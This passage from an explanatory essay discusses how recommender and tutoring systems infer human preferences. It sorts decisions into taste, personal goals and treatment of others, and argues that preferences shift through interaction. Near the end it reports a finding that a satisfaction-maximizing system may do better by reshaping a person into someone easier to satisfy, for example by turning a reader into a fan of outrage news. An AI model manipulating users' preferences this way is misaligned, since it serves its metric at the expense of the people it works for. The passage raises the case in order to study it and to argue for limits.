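Developers could also vary the target according to the stakes. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a home robot might adapt to its user's preferences, while the designers of safety-critical systems such as driverless cars may need to set limits in advance. Developers could extend this idea by distinguishing between taste, personal goals and the treatment of other people.

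| Kind of decision | Evidence to start from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taste, such as the length of an answer | Recent choices | They also reflect habits, defaults and a limited menu |
| Personal goals, such as learning a subject | Goals stated after reflection | People may name goals they think they ought to have |
| Treatment of others, such as hiring | Rules that people can defend to those affected | The people affected may have no say in the rules |

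In matters of taste, people's choices often reveal preferences they have trouble describing, as Ellis and Huang's lottery players showed. Stated interests can still be useful. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a working news service that ranks articles once by readers' chosen topics and once by their clicks, then merges the rankings. The service's developers found few standard measures for checking whether the merged ranking matches what readers asked for.

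Personal goals are harder because following someone's choices may defeat their goal. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. This conflict is like the one in the two-selves model. A tutor could follow the learner's stated goal by default and treat repeated requests as a sign that the exercises are too hard or that the goal has changed.

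The weakness of this approach is that many decisions belong in more than one row. Reading outrage news is a matter of taste, and wanting to read less of it is a personal goal. Reading it also affects others, since readers may become more hostile to their political opponents and their clicks may influence what the app shows everyone else. Whoever classifies a decision therefore largely determines the result. For example, the company could call its recruiters' preferences a taste in colleagues and so avoid having to justify them to applicants. If a choice seriously harms someone else, it seems reasonable to put it in the last row even if it also involves taste.

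### What if there is no fixed value to find?

All these methods can fail if the value changes while the system is trying to learn it. The Bayesian model assumes that the news user had a preference before the app asked, and that asking and recommending didn't alter it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that people form and revise their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI. They cite a randomized study before the 2018 US election in which people who deactivated Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. An app that measured these people's preferences while they were using Facebook might have learned preferences that Facebook had helped to create.

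In Kanwal and Tran's model, the person's preferences and beliefs change at every step, in response to both the AI's actions and the way its designers present them. A developer should therefore also control how the system influences people, and the paper proposes five constraints:

- the system should not set a person's short-term wants against their goals and values
- the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it
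- the system should change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with what would have happened otherwise
- it should not worsen the factual errors on which preferences depend
- the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open

Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason for such limits in an appendix, where they show that a system designed to maximize a person's expected satisfaction may do better by changing the person into someone easier to satisfy. If the app turned a reluctant reader into a fan of outrage news, she might approve in retrospect. The second constraint wouldn't rule this out, but the third might.

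Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, how much change to allow and which baseline to use. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention could protect existing addiction or discrimination. A stricter rule, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues, allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so a system that followed it would often do nothing.

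Developers still need to estimate preferences despite this objection, because they can't limit changes in preferences without estimating what people want at different times. But the objection does mean that an estimate needs a date and that old evidence should count for less. The research Kanwal and Tran cite suggests that choosing something changes people's preferences most when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. A fixed value may be a reasonable approximation for a firm conviction over a few weeks, but a poor one for a taste that the app helped to form. Kanwal and Tran would scale the safeguards to a system's influence, so an app that selects someone's news every day for years would need much stronger safeguards than a tool that person uses once.
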